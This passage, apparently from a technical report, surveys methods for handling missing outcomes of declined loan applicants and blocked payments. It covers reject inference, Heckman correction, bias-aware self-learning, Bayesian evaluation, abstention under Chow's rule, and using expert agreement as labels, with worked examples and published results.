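| At random | 16% |
| Least likely to have had a label | 9% |
| Most uncertain prediction | 0% |

These figures measure how precisely one can state a model's risk, not whether the model improves. When Mansouri retrained the model on the recovered labels, those chosen by the rule led to slightly lower tail losses than random ones (0.854 against 0.868) but slightly higher average errors (0.136 against 0.135). Low tail risk isn't a sufficient goal either, because a model that gives everyone a probability of 50% has a tail loss of exactly 0.25 and no ambiguity but cannot tell one applicant from another.

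The method works only for labels that exist. The lender had labels in this case because it had made the loans, but a bank has none for the loans it refused, so the method cannot help with those.

### Improvements that hold whatever the labels are

Sometimes an organisation can choose between two decision rules without learning the hidden labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers* studies this for rules judged on accuracy and fairness. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups of people, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Such comparisons matter legally in the United States, where an employer's selection procedure can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate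 needs.

One way to test an existing rule is to assume that it is right about every case whose label is missing. If another rule still makes fewer errors, it is better whatever the missing labels really are. For example, suppose a bank is reviewing a rule that refuses a certain kind of applicant. In the past, its officers accepted 600 of every 1,000 such applicants, and 540 of those 600 repaid. The test assumes that the 400 they declined would all have defaulted. Refusing everyone would then be wrong 540 times, compared with 460 times for accepting everyone. If any of the 400 would have repaid, the advantage of accepting everyone is even larger.

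The paper proves that when an existing rule fails this test, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in acceptance rates, and it shows how to construct the alternative that guarantees the largest improvement. However, the test is hard to fail. Had the officers accepted only 500 of the 1,000, with 450 repaying, refusing everyone would be wrong 450 times and accepting everyone up to 550 times, so the comparison would be inconclusive. The method also requires some labels of each outcome for every kind of case, so it can't be used on the cases that a system with a hard cut-off declines. It counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas a default may cost a bank four times what a good loan earns. The researchers are still developing software and have not yet published results from applying the method to real data.

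### Methods, assumptions and failures

| Method | Main assumption | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Labels missing at random, overlap, correct acceptance model | Single estimate | Decision-makers used unrecorded information |
| Doubly robust formula | Labels missing at random, overlap, one of two models correct | Single estimate | Becomes pure extrapolation where nobody was accepted |
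| Several decision-makers, exact | Random assignment, no effect except through the decision, disagreements unrelated to risk | Single estimate | Disagreements concern riskier cases than average |
| Contraction | Random assignment, one lenient decision-maker | Failure rate of a lenient decision-maker plus a model | Cannot evaluate a model more lenient than any person |
| Several decision-makers, range | Random assignment, no effect except through the decision | Range | Wide if everyone is strict |
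| Sensitivity analysis | Declined cases differ by at most a stated factor | Range | Factor set too low |
| Targeted recovery | Hidden labels exist, plus a stated factor | Narrower range | Impossible for refused loans |
| Worst-case range | None about the decisions | Range | Too wide to support a decision |

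## Reject inference: assigning labels to declined applicants

Many lenders give each declined applicant a single estimated outcome, "good" for repayment or "bad" for default, because they can't train a scorecard (the credit industry's term for a scoring model) on a range of possible outcomes. They then train on these labels alongside the real ones. In the usual workflow, which MathWorks documents for users of its software, the lender builds a model on accepted applicants, infers whether each declined applicant is good or bad, combines the two groups, fits a new scorecard and validates it.

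Researchers have argued about reject inference for over thirty years. *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) describes most of the methods as empirical. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that researchers are still divided, with some attributing any benefit to chance and others expecting moderate gains. Few studies can resolve the disagreement, because hardly any lender knows how the applicants it declined would have behaved.

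### What each method assumes

Suppose a bank's current model gives each of 100 declined applicants a 30% chance of default. The common methods would label them as follows:

| Method | Labels | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as bad | 100 bad | Nobody the bank refused would have repaid |
| Hard cutoff at 50% | 100 good | Everyone below the cutoff would repay |
| Hard cutoff at 20% | 100 bad | Everyone above the cutoff would default |
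| Parceling, multiplier 1 | 30 bad, 70 good | Declined applicants default as often as borrowers with the same score |
| Parceling, multiplier 2 | 60 bad, 40 good | Declined applicants default twice as often |
| Self-learning | None yet | The model's most confident predictions are right |

In parceling, the bank groups declined applicants by score and randomly labels some in each group as defaults. The share it labels this way is the default rate of borrowers with similar scores, times a multiplier. The multiplier is the bank's guess at how much riskier declined applicants are than those borrowers. It plays the same role as the factor Γ in a sensitivity analysis, except that the bank chooses one value instead of reporting a range. Parceling is still in use, and *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) applies a version of it to subprime borrowers.

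Self-learning is a more cautious form of the self-training described earlier. In each round, the bank labels only the applicants about whom the model is most confident.

Some lenders look for real outcomes instead, such as how a refused applicant handled a loan from another lender. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) cites a study of business leases in which credit bureau records of this kind brought the predicted share of bad cases much closer to the actual share. The industry also counts reweighting, often called augmentation, as reject inference, although it assigns no labels.

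### When no correction is needed

A model trained only on borrowers can still be correct for all applicants, even though borrowers are rarely representative of them. Suppose 1,000 applicants have steady jobs and 1,000 do not, and that 90% of the first group and 60% of the second would repay. The bank lends to 900 of the first group and 100 of the second, choosing at random within each. Of these borrowers, 87% repay, compared with 75% if the bank had lent to every applicant. A model trained on the borrowers still correctly estimates a repayment rate of 90% for the first group and 60% for the second.

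When labels are missing at random, a model that correctly describes borrowers also describes everyone else with the same features. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) illustrates this with a straight line. If the true relationship is straight, borrowers from the upper part of the range still lie on it, and reweighting them only makes the estimated line less precise.

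Filling in labels adds no information in this situation either. Fitting an unpenalised logistic regression means choosing coefficients that make the sum of (y − p)x over all training rows zero, where y is the outcome, p the predicted probability and x a feature. If the bank adds each declined applicant with p as the label, the new rows contribute (p − p)x = 0, so the coefficients do not change and only the apparent sample size grows.

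Even with a correct model, the bank can choose the wrong cut-off. Crook and Banasik warn against setting it so that the predicted number of bad cases matches the actual number among borrowers. In the example, this would class 13% of cases as bad, when 25% of applicants are.

Labels are missing at random only if the new model includes every feature that the old one used to make decisions and that affects repayment (Hand and Henley, 1993). Suppose the old scorecard penalised applicants with a county court judgment, an English court's order to pay a debt, and the new one ignores it. Among applicants with identical features in the new model, those who were declined will then be more likely to have a judgment. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a privacy law or a change of data supplier can remove a feature in this way. Labels that were missing at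 random then become missing not at random, even though no loan officer overrode the scorecard.

### The Heckman model

Heckman's selection model tries to infer the effect of unrecorded information from the accepted loans themselves. The version for loans uses two equations:

The bank accepts if f(X) + u > 0.

The borrower defaults if g(X) + v > 0.

Here u stands for whatever influenced the decision besides the recorded features, and v for whatever else influences default. If loan officers noticed good signs that nobody recorded, a high u tends to go with a low v. The model estimates that correlation, often in two steps:

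1. Fit a model of acceptance, which gives each borrower an acceptance probability.
2. Calculate how large u must have been, on average, for someone with that probability to get a loan. If u follows a standard normal distribution, the answer is φ(z)/Φ(z), called the inverse Mills ratio, where Φ(z) is the acceptance probability and φ is the normal density. Add this number as a feature when fitting the default model.

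The ratio is about 0.2 for a borrower who had a 90% chance of acceptance and 1.8 for one who had a 10% chance. If borrowers who were unlikely to be accepted default less than their recorded features suggest, the officers probably knew something that wasn't recorded, and the coefficient on the ratio measures how much it mattered. The bank leaves the ratio out for a new applicant, whom nobody has judged yet.

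The Heckman model needs its assumption of normally distributed errors to be roughly right, and it works best when something affects acceptance but not repayment, such as which officer handled the case. Banasik and Crook show that it helps only if the decision-makers used extra information that predicts repayment and is missing from both equations. If a bank follows its scorecard exactly, the error term u in the acceptance equation is zero and can't correlate with the error in the repayment equation, so the model can't correct even the bias caused by a dropped feature.

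Other corrections for labels missing not at random also depend on information that the data may not contain. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such correction, which researchers had applied to 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The paper concludes that these data do not identify the quantity the correction was meant to adjust for, so a plausible-looking result could have come mainly from the method's assumptions.

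### How invented labels confirm themselves

A model trained on its own guesses can become falsely certain, as an earlier example showed. Those guesses can also outweigh real outcomes that arrive later. Suppose a bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 50%. In one segment, all applicants have the same features and 60% would repay. The bank has made 20 loans in this segment, of which only 9 were repaid, and has declined another 980 people. The table compares four ways of treating the declined applicants. The last column shows the estimated repayment rate after the bank lends to 100 more people as an experiment and 60 repay.

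| Treatment of the 980 | Estimated repayment rate | After 100 more loans |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 45% | 58% |
| Hard cutoff, so all are bad | 0.9% | 6% |
| Label all at random, 45% good | 45% | 46% |
| Label only 20 at random, 45% good | 45% | 56% |

The hard cutoff turns mild doubt into near certainty. The model still looks perfectly calibrated if the bank checks it on held-out rows of the same combined data, because the predicted rate and the rate in those rows are both about 0.9%. Random labels don't change the estimate, but 980 of them still outweigh 100 real loans, so the bank keeps refusing a profitable segment. If there are only 20 invented labels, the real loans outweigh them.

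When applicants have different features, the bank's choice of which ones to label also matters. Self-learning starts with the most confident predictions, which can have the least data behind them. The earlier logistic regression, trained on people with at most two missed payments, gave an applicant with ten missed payments a 0.7% chance of repaying. Self-learning would record that applicant as a default in its first round. A filter that first removes applicants unlike any borrower keeps such extrapolations out of the training data.

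The same circularity can appear without retraining. *AI-BAAM* (2025) built a scorecard for small Malaysian businesses from bank statements and then used it to score the rejected applicants. The scorecard rated none of them low-risk, and the paper took this as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine risk. But a scorecard can give rejected applicants poor scores whether or not they would have repaid.

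*Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring* argues that lenders should use reject inference mainly to reproduce their underwriters' judgement, not to predict more accurately. Agreement with past refusals counts as success for that purpose, but it is not evidence about whether the declined applicants would have repaid. The paper also reports the sceptics' view that the only robust approach is to accept some rejected applicants and observe whether they repay.

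### Tests with almost no refusals

Banasik and Crook had data from a credit supplier that, for a period in 1997, accepted virtually everyone and recorded whom it would normally have refused. The sample covers 12,208 applicants, about two thirds of whom the supplier would usually have accepted.

In a 2002 paper, a model trained only on the people the supplier would normally have accepted had an AUROC of 0.7818 across all applicants. A model trained on everyone had an AUROC of 0.7837, so even knowing all the missing outcomes would have added only 0.0019. Reweighting the accepted applicants lowered the first model's AUROC to 0.7765.

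The 2007 paper made the problem harder by inventing a stricter acceptance rule and training on the top fifth of English and Welsh applicants.

| Training data and method | AUROC, all applicants |
|---|---|
| Top fifth, logistic regression | 0.782 |
| Top fifth, reweighted logistic regression | 0.736 |
| Top fifth, probit regression | 0.784 |
| Top fifth, Heckman-type probit | 0.784 |
| Everyone, logistic regression | 0.805 |

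Neither method helped, although there was now room for improvement. The Heckman-type model found almost no correlation between u and v, so it had nothing to correct. Reweighting failed because it used 167 applicants who were accepted, although the acceptance model had predicted refusal, to represent 5,157 who were refused. Of the 167, 90% repaid, compared with 61% of the refused applicants.

Adjusting the cut-off was simpler and worked better. The model trained on the top fifth classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly. Basing the cut-off on the true share of good applicants raised this to 72.6%, and training on everyone raised it to 73.7%. The adjustment therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement using only the overall repayment rate among applicants, which lenders can estimate from a small random release.

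### Bias-aware self-learning

Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a form of self-learning with several safeguards against self-confirmation. It works as follows:

1. Train an isolation forest on accepted applicants. This algorithm measures how unusual a case is by how few random splits separate it from the rest. Use it to drop the declined applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, and optionally those who resemble them most.
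2. Draw a random share of the remaining declined applicants.
3. Score them with a regularised logistic regression, which gives extreme probabilities less often than the final model does.
4. Label the safest few as good and a larger number of the riskiest as bad, since declined applicants should default more often. Leave everyone else unlabelled.
5. Add the labelled cases to the training data and fit the final scorecard, which uses boosted decision trees.
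6. Repeat from step 2 with the same score thresholds, and stop when an evaluation that includes declined applicants no longer improves.

On the real loans described below, the researchers dropped the least similar 1% of declined applicants, sampled 30% of the rest, and labelled the safest 1% and riskiest 2% of that sample. From about 18,000 declined applicants, the first round would add only around 160 invented labels.

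The first test of the method used a simulated lender that accepted 15% of applicants from a population in which 70% were bad risks. The lender retrained its model on its accepted loans for 500 rounds. The main measure was the bad rate, which is the share of defaulters among the applicants the model considered safest, averaged over cutoffs from the safest 20% to the safest 40%. The estimate from accepted cases was 0.014, but the actual bad rate was 0.2095. The uncorrected model also gave applicants more optimistic scores than a model trained on all applicants did.

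Part of that gap arises because the safest 20–40% of the top 15% make up only 3–6% of all applicants. No model could achieve 0.014 on the whole population. Only 30% of applicants are good, so even a perfect model would have to accept some bad ones at acceptance rates above 30%, and its average bad rate would be about 0.07.

Training on accepted cases alone raised the true bad rate by about six percentage points, and bias-aware self-learning removed a quarter of that increase. In a related experiment, the best versions labelled only about 3–9% of declined applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the population, but the incorrect labels made the scorecard worse.

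### Results on randomly approved loans

The researchers then used records from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Based on their scores, Monedo had accepted 39,579 applicants and declined 18,047. It had also lent to a random sample of 1,967 applicants without scoring them. Of the borrowers accepted on their scores, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% in the random sample.

The table shows how models performed on the random sample. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Partial AUROC covers only cut-offs that accept at most 20% of bad applicants, as a strict lender's would.

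| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Partial AUROC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore declined applicants | 0.7984 | 0.1819 | 0.6919 | 0.2388 |
| Label all as bad | 0.6676 | 0.2347 | 0.6384 | 0.3141 |
| Hard cutoff | 0.8033 | 0.1830 | 0.6790 | 0.2458 |
| Parceling | 0.8038 | 0.1804 | 0.6885 | 0.2396 |
| Two-step Heckman | 0.8034 | 0.1828 | 0.6934 | 0.2381 |
| Reweighting | 0.8040 | 0.1840 | 0.6961 | 0.2346 |
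| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.8166 | 0.1761 | 0.7075 | 0.2211 |

Bias-aware self-learning did best on every measure. It would lead to about 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans than ignoring declined applicants. Ordinary self-learning had a bad rate of 0.2387, no better than ignoring declined applicants, and adding only the filter lowered that to 0.2312. Random sampling improved AUROC slightly but not the bad rate.

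The paper's standard errors, about 0.001 for AUROC, are too small because they are calculated as if 100 results from the same 1,967 loans came from separate samples. An AUROC of 0.80 on that many loans has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing models on the same loans cancels much of this noise, so the gain from bias-aware self-learning is probably real. Differences of a few thousandths between the other methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

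An earlier version of the method, described in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), gained less on data from the same lender, raising the AUROC from 0.8007 to 0.8070. The study also shows that a lender without a random sample can mistake a harmful method for a helpful one. Labelling all declined applicants as bad raised the AUROC from 0.7297 to 0.7332 on accepted loans but lowered it from 0.8007 to 0.6797 on the random sample.

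### Bayesian evaluation

Since most lenders have no random sample, Kozodoi and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate how a scorecard would perform on all applicants:

1. Put together accepted applicants, with their real outcomes, and declined ones from the same period, in the proportions in which they applied.
2. Give each declined applicant a probability of default, called the prior. It can come from the lender's current scorecard.
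3. Draw a random label for each declined applicant from that probability.
4. Calculate the metric on everyone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average settles.

In the earlier example, three repayers scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.82 and two defaulters scored 0.88 and 0.81, for an AUROC of 0.83. Suppose two declined applicants with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 are added, and those scores are used as their chances of repaying. The AUROC is then between 0.50 and 0.92, depending on the labels drawn, and averages 0.72. If the prior gives them chances of 20% and 10% instead, the average is 0.86. The evaluation depends heavily on the prior, and the procedure never updates the prior because no new outcomes arrive.

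The method did very well on the Monedo data. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in estimating each metric's value on the random sample. Doubly robust estimation works only for metrics that the analyst can calculate loan by loan.

| Evaluation method | AUROC | Brier score | Partial AUROC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.1234 | 0.0306 | 0.0983 | 0.0356 |
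| Reweighting | 0.1277 | 0.0348 | 0.0826 | 0.0315 |
| Doubly robust | – | 0.0506 | – | 0.1167 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.0111 | 0.0073 | 0.0351 | 0.0130 |

### Is better evaluation worth more than better training?

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders have more to gain from better evaluation than from better training. For an average loan of $375, with half the money lost on a default, they estimate that bias-aware self-learning adds $2.97 of profit per loan and Bayesian evaluation adds $29.27. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that evaluation adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 per loan, but even $21 is much more than the gain from self-learning.

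However, the first gain comes from choosing better borrowers at a given acceptance rate, and the second from choosing the acceptance rate itself. With these loan terms, a lender breaks even when about 30% of its borrowers default, and two thirds of Monedo's applicants were bad risks, so accepting too many applicants is very expensive. A lender whose budget fixes its acceptance rate would not get the second gain. The two methods also overlap, since bias-aware self-learning uses Bayesian evaluation to decide when to stop.

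The prior is a more serious weakness because it can hide the fault that a lender most needs to find. In the earlier example of a regression without an intercept, the model gave declined applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would have repaid. If the model's own scores were used as the prior, nearly every random label would be a default, and the measured Brier score for these applicants would be 0.007 instead of the true 0.986.

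In the simulations, adding random errors or a constant shift to the prior made Bayesian evaluation less accurate, but it was still more accurate than evaluation on accepted cases. When the prior came from the model under test, the error in the estimated bad rate fell from 0.20 to 0.09. The much better result at Monedo suggests that its scores happened to extrapolate well. Another lender can't assume that its own scores will, but a few hundred loans granted at random would show whether its prior is roughly right.

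Accepted applicants make up 69% of the scored applicants in the Monedo data, yet the paper gives the lender's usual acceptance rate as 20–40%. With 69% accepted, a default rate of 39% among accepted applicants and 66% overall would require 125% of declined applicants to default, which is impossible. The dataset must therefore leave out many declined applicants, or the random sample must come from a riskier population. Either problem would matter for a method that relies on having accepted and declined applicants in the right proportions.

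The benefits also depend on how selective the lender is. In the simulation, bias-aware self-learning helped at acceptance rates below 20%, and Bayesian evaluation helped most when the lender accepted few applicants. That fits Banasik and Crook's finding that a lender accepting two thirds of applicants had almost nothing to gain from better training. Monedo's models used 2,409 features, and the gains on its data were modest with far fewer features.

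The best method also depends on how the lender makes decisions. Monedo's decisions were fully automatic, which suits methods that assume labels are missing at random. In simulations where staff overrode the scorecard using a hidden feature, the Heckman model outperformed bias-aware self-learning once overrides affected more than about 20% of applications (the paper's discussion gives 25%). With few overrides, the Heckman model did very badly. A bank should therefore check how often its staff override the scorecard before choosing between the two methods.

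### Judging the labels without random loans

The 2019 study proposed a measure called kickout, which needs no outcomes or prior for declined applicants. The lender scores a held-out group of accepted applicants and picks the safest. It then adds declined applicants to the group, picks again with a model trained on the inferred labels, and checks which of its original choices were dropped. The measure is positive if the new model drops a larger share of the bad borrowers originally picked than of the good ones.

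For example, suppose the first model picks 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, and the second drops 16 of the good (20%) and 10 of the bad (50%). Kickout is then 0.3. Across 28 versions of self-learning, the ranking by AUROC on the random sample had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking by kickout and about zero with the ranking by AUROC on accepted loans.

But kickout does not reflect who replaces the borrowers who drop out. If 20 of the 26 replacements would default, the number of bad borrowers rises from 20 to 30 even though kickout is positive.

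*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) builds on this measure and, like bias-aware self-learning, labels only cases that have confident predictions and resemble accepted ones. A later version, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between AUROC and the kickout-based measure. A lender without randomly approved loans has no clear way to decide which to favour.

Mansouri notes that LendingClub's public files record the amount requested for rejected applications, but for issued loans they record an amount that the lender may already have reduced. If a researcher labels most rejected applications as bad, a model could learn to detect this difference in recording instead of risk.

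Payment companies have begun to use similar methods for blocked transactions. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes the scoring rule used to train a fraud-blocking policy, using both blocked and approved payments. The policy's value-weighted precision was on average 3.36 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on approved payments alone. The researchers warn against treating the inferred values as true labels, because they rely on existing fraud scores and can pass on the old policy's bias.

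*SR-Fraud* (2026) uses replayed data to compare inferred labels for blocked payments with the true labels. The system released the same type of payment with either set of labels. It caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a fixed model when it used inferred labels, and 15.0 points more when it used true ones. The inferred labels were good enough to choose a group of payments to release, but the researchers caution that these labels do not establish whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

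## Abstention and human review

A system can pass a doubtful case to a person instead of deciding it. Researchers call this abstention, or the reject option, where "reject" means declining to decide, not refusing an applicant. Abstention is limited as a remedy for overconfidence because the usual rule for choosing which cases to review relies on the model's own confidence, and the reviewer provides an opinion rather than the missing outcome.

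### Chow's rule

Under the standard rule, which C. K. Chow proposed in a 1957 paper on character recognition, the system should abstain whenever its best automatic decision has a higher expected cost than a review.

Suppose a $100 payment has an estimated fraud probability f. As in the earlier release budget, accepting a fraudulent payment costs $194 and blocking a legitimate one costs $20, so the expected cost is 194f for accepting and 20(1 − f) for blocking. Suppose also that a review costs $5 and is always correct, because the analyst can reach the cardholder.

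| Fraud probability | Accept | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.94 | $19.80 | $5 | Accept |
| 10% | $19.40 | $18.00 | $5 | Review |
| 40% | $77.60 | $12.00 | $5 | Review |
| 90% | $174.60 | $2.00 | $5 | Block |

Review is the cheapest option when the probability of fraud is between 2.6% and 75%. If analysts misjudge 5% of both fraudulent and legitimate payments, the cost of their mistakes narrows this range to between 3.2% and 49%. For a $1,000 purchase, an error-free review still costs $5 but the other costs are ten times as high, so the range is 0.26% to 97.5%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form of the rule in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case.

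If both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of c, the rule is to abstain when the probability lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is below, between or above these two cut-offs. If c is 0.2, for instance, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A poorly calibrated model can therefore still follow the rule, as long as its calibration errors don't move probabilities across a cut-off.

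### Why confident errors escape review

Overconfidence can move cases across the cut-off between human review and automatic decision. Suppose the model gives a 99% fraud probability to a group of $100 payments, of which only 40% are fraudulent, and that blocking a legitimate payment costs $20. Based on the model's probability, the expected cost of blocking one of these payments is 20 cents, so the system blocks it without a review. The true expected cost is $12, and a perfect review would save $7 of it. The system would have reviewed these payments if the model had been less sure. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice.

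*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the rule for a fixed model. The best choice of when to abstain depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the payments above, the true expected log loss is about 2.8. The divergence accounts for 2.1 of that, and the other 0.7 is uncertainty that even a perfect model would face. The expected loss calculated from the model's own probabilities is only 0.06. The operator would need outcomes for the payments it blocks to calculate the divergence.

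Recalibration fits a function that converts a model's scores into more accurate probabilities. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that the usual kind, which is monotone, does little to improve which cases a system selects. A monotone function keeps scores in the same order, so an operator that reviews the least confident 5% of cases will pick the same 5% before and after. With fixed cut-offs, recalibration can bring more cases into the review band, but only in order of score. To reach a genuine customer scored at 99%, the operator would also have to review every blocked payment with a lower score.

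Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a model would get 80% of all cases right and answers 90% of all cases, the ideal accuracy on the answered cases is 80/90, or 89%. On a standard image dataset, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal largely unchanged. It can change how cases rank by confidence only slightly when there are several classes, and not at all in a yes-or-no model. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most because it changes the ranking.

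The gap widened when the test data differed from the training data, for example when cancer images came from a different hospital. Declined cases also differ from the accepted cases on which a model trains, so the model's confidence is probably less reliable for them too. The experiments didn't test this directly, since every test image had a label.

Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, select cases by their features instead of by confidence. They train the selection rule and the recalibration together, so the system sets aside cases that a simple recalibration cannot fit. They warn that recalibrating with a single parameter can make calibration worse in some regions. But their method learns from labelled examples from the population it will be used on, and these are unavailable when labels are selective.

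### Triggers that do not use the model's confidence

One alternative is to refer cases that are far from any labelled case to a human reviewer. The bank measures the distance from each applicant to the nearest accepted borrowers, and refers the applicant if that distance is larger than it is for 99% of accepted borrowers. This requires no outcomes for declined cases. Choosing a distance measure is difficult, because two applicants can match on hundreds of minor features and differ on the one that matters.

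A system can also refer to a human reviewer any case on which equally good models of different kinds give very different answers, the same disagreement an auditor looks for. As in an audit, agreement is weak evidence that the models are right if they share a mistaken assumption.

A third trigger is a rule that the system may not automatically decline cases in any region without recent labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar suggestion in a 2018 paper. They observe that existing methods for deferring to people need an estimate of the model's accuracy, which selective labels make unavailable for the cases that matter. They propose deferring according to the selection bias itself. To apply the rule, the bank divides applicants into regions by score and by the features in its credit policy, then counts the outcomes in each region from the past year. It might require 100 per region, enough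 to estimate a repayment rate to within about 10 percentage points.

| Declined applicants | Distance | Disagreement | No recent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten missed payments, when no borrower had more than two | Refers | Refers | Refers |
| Given a 0.7% chance of repaying by the regression without an intercept | Refers | Refers only if some models have an intercept | Refers |
| New customers in a score band where the bank accepted only existing ones | Depends on the weight given to customer status | Depends on the models | Refers only if the regions separate the two groups |
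| Refused for reasons nobody recorded | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The third trigger is the least vulnerable to model overconfidence, but it takes a lot of staff time. In the earlier audit example, the bank had outcomes for three of the 3,000 applications that scored below 0.70. The rule would send all 3,000, a quarter of the bank's applications, to human review, which would take 1,500 hours a year at half an hour each. Review also doesn't fix the problem if the reviewers decline everyone, because the region will still lack labels the following year.

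### What a review yields

An analyst who phones the cardholder and learns that a blocked payment was genuine has recovered a hidden label. Databases often store that result as "reviewed: legitimate", which is also how they store the opinion of an analyst who only looked at the payment on a screen and thought it looked genuine.

Suppose analysts review 1,000 blocked payments, of which 200 are legitimate. They correctly clear 140 of these and wrongly clear 40 of the 800 frauds. In total they clear 18% of the payments, close to the true 20%, so their overall clearance rate looks accurate. But the 60 legitimate payments they missed may have something in common, such as a customer travelling abroad. A model trained on the analysts' opinions will learn to classify such payments as fraudulent, and later reviews by the same analysts will seem to confirm its predictions.

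Datasets should store reviewers' opinions and outcomes in separate columns. Reviewers should also judge each case before seeing the model's score. If they see the score first, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

### Expert agreement as a label

An opinion deserves more weight when many experts share it. The earlier proposal to use such agreement as a label became a full method in the work of De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. It suits ordinary records, in which only one expert has judged each case:

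1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions. Every case has a decision, so selective labels don't affect this model.
2. Find the cases for which it predicts one of the two decisions with at least 95% probability.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's past cases counted slightly more. Drop the cases in which a few experts dominate the prediction or experts pull in opposite directions, unless nobody's influence is large enough to matter.
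4. Use the experts' decision as the label for the remaining cases, and the observed outcome for all others.

The third step is necessary because organisations rarely assign cases at random. If one hotline worker takes most of the night calls, a model may confidently predict decisions about those calls only because it has learned that worker's habits.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a version that abstains where experts agree and makes predictions elsewhere. Under selective labels, cases that experts consistently decline have no observed outcomes, so this version can refer cases that Chow's rule would miss.

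The researchers first simulated 20 triage experts using real emergency-department records. Patients needed priority if they would later be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or reported severe pain, but the outcome data showed only admissions. A model trained on outcomes alone had an AUROC of 0.80 for identifying patients who needed priority. Adding the labels the experts agreed on raised the AUROC to 0.86, even when the experts made so many mistakes about other patients that a model trained only on their decisions scored 0.43.

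The researchers then made the experts biased against women:

| Simulated bias | AUROC, outcomes only | AUROC, with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees nearly all the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

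In the first three rows, the experts' decisions vary or depend on one person, so the method mostly leaves those cases out. In the last row, the experts all agree, and the method records their prejudice as fact. Nobody can detect this from the decisions alone. The researchers suggest checking how much the expert labels change the gap between groups' selection rates as a warning sign. The change was 59 percentage points in the failed case and 10 to 21 points in the others, so a change doesn't prove bias, but a very large one needs an explanation.

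They next applied the method to 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County child-maltreatment hotline, all from before the county introduced a risk model. The training outcome was whether a child went into care. For testing, they held back whether the investigator found the allegation substantiated and whether the family was offered services. The model with expert labels was considerably more precise than one trained only on placements at identifying substantiated cases and families offered services, and about as good at predicting placements. A model trained only on the workers' decisions was much worse at predicting placements. Adding expert labels made little difference to the racial make-up of the highest-scoring calls, of which 50.0% involved a Black child, compared with 48.8% without those labels.

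These results provide little evidence about calls that nobody investigated, because the researchers could measure precision only on investigated calls. In their 2018 analysis of the same hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues found many calls that workers would almost certainly investigate but few that they would almost certainly screen out. The improvement therefore probably comes mainly from recognising risks that don't lead to placement, not from filling in missing outcomes. In 2018 the researchers also found an improvement for screened-out calls in partly synthetic data, but they had defined the experts' confident decisions to screen out calls as correct.

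### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Many patients in intensive care are comatose after their heart has stopped and restarted. If doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody can then learn whether the patient would have woken up. If every such death is recorded as a failure to recover, a model learns to predict when doctors withdraw treatment rather than who could recover. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared several plausible ways to label these patients. The resulting models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes but made materially different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown.

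For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 experts from several countries to review 1,431 patients from one hospital who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four experts saw each patient's records, scans and brain recordings on a video call and could ask questions. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The project took 1,032 hours of the experts' time.

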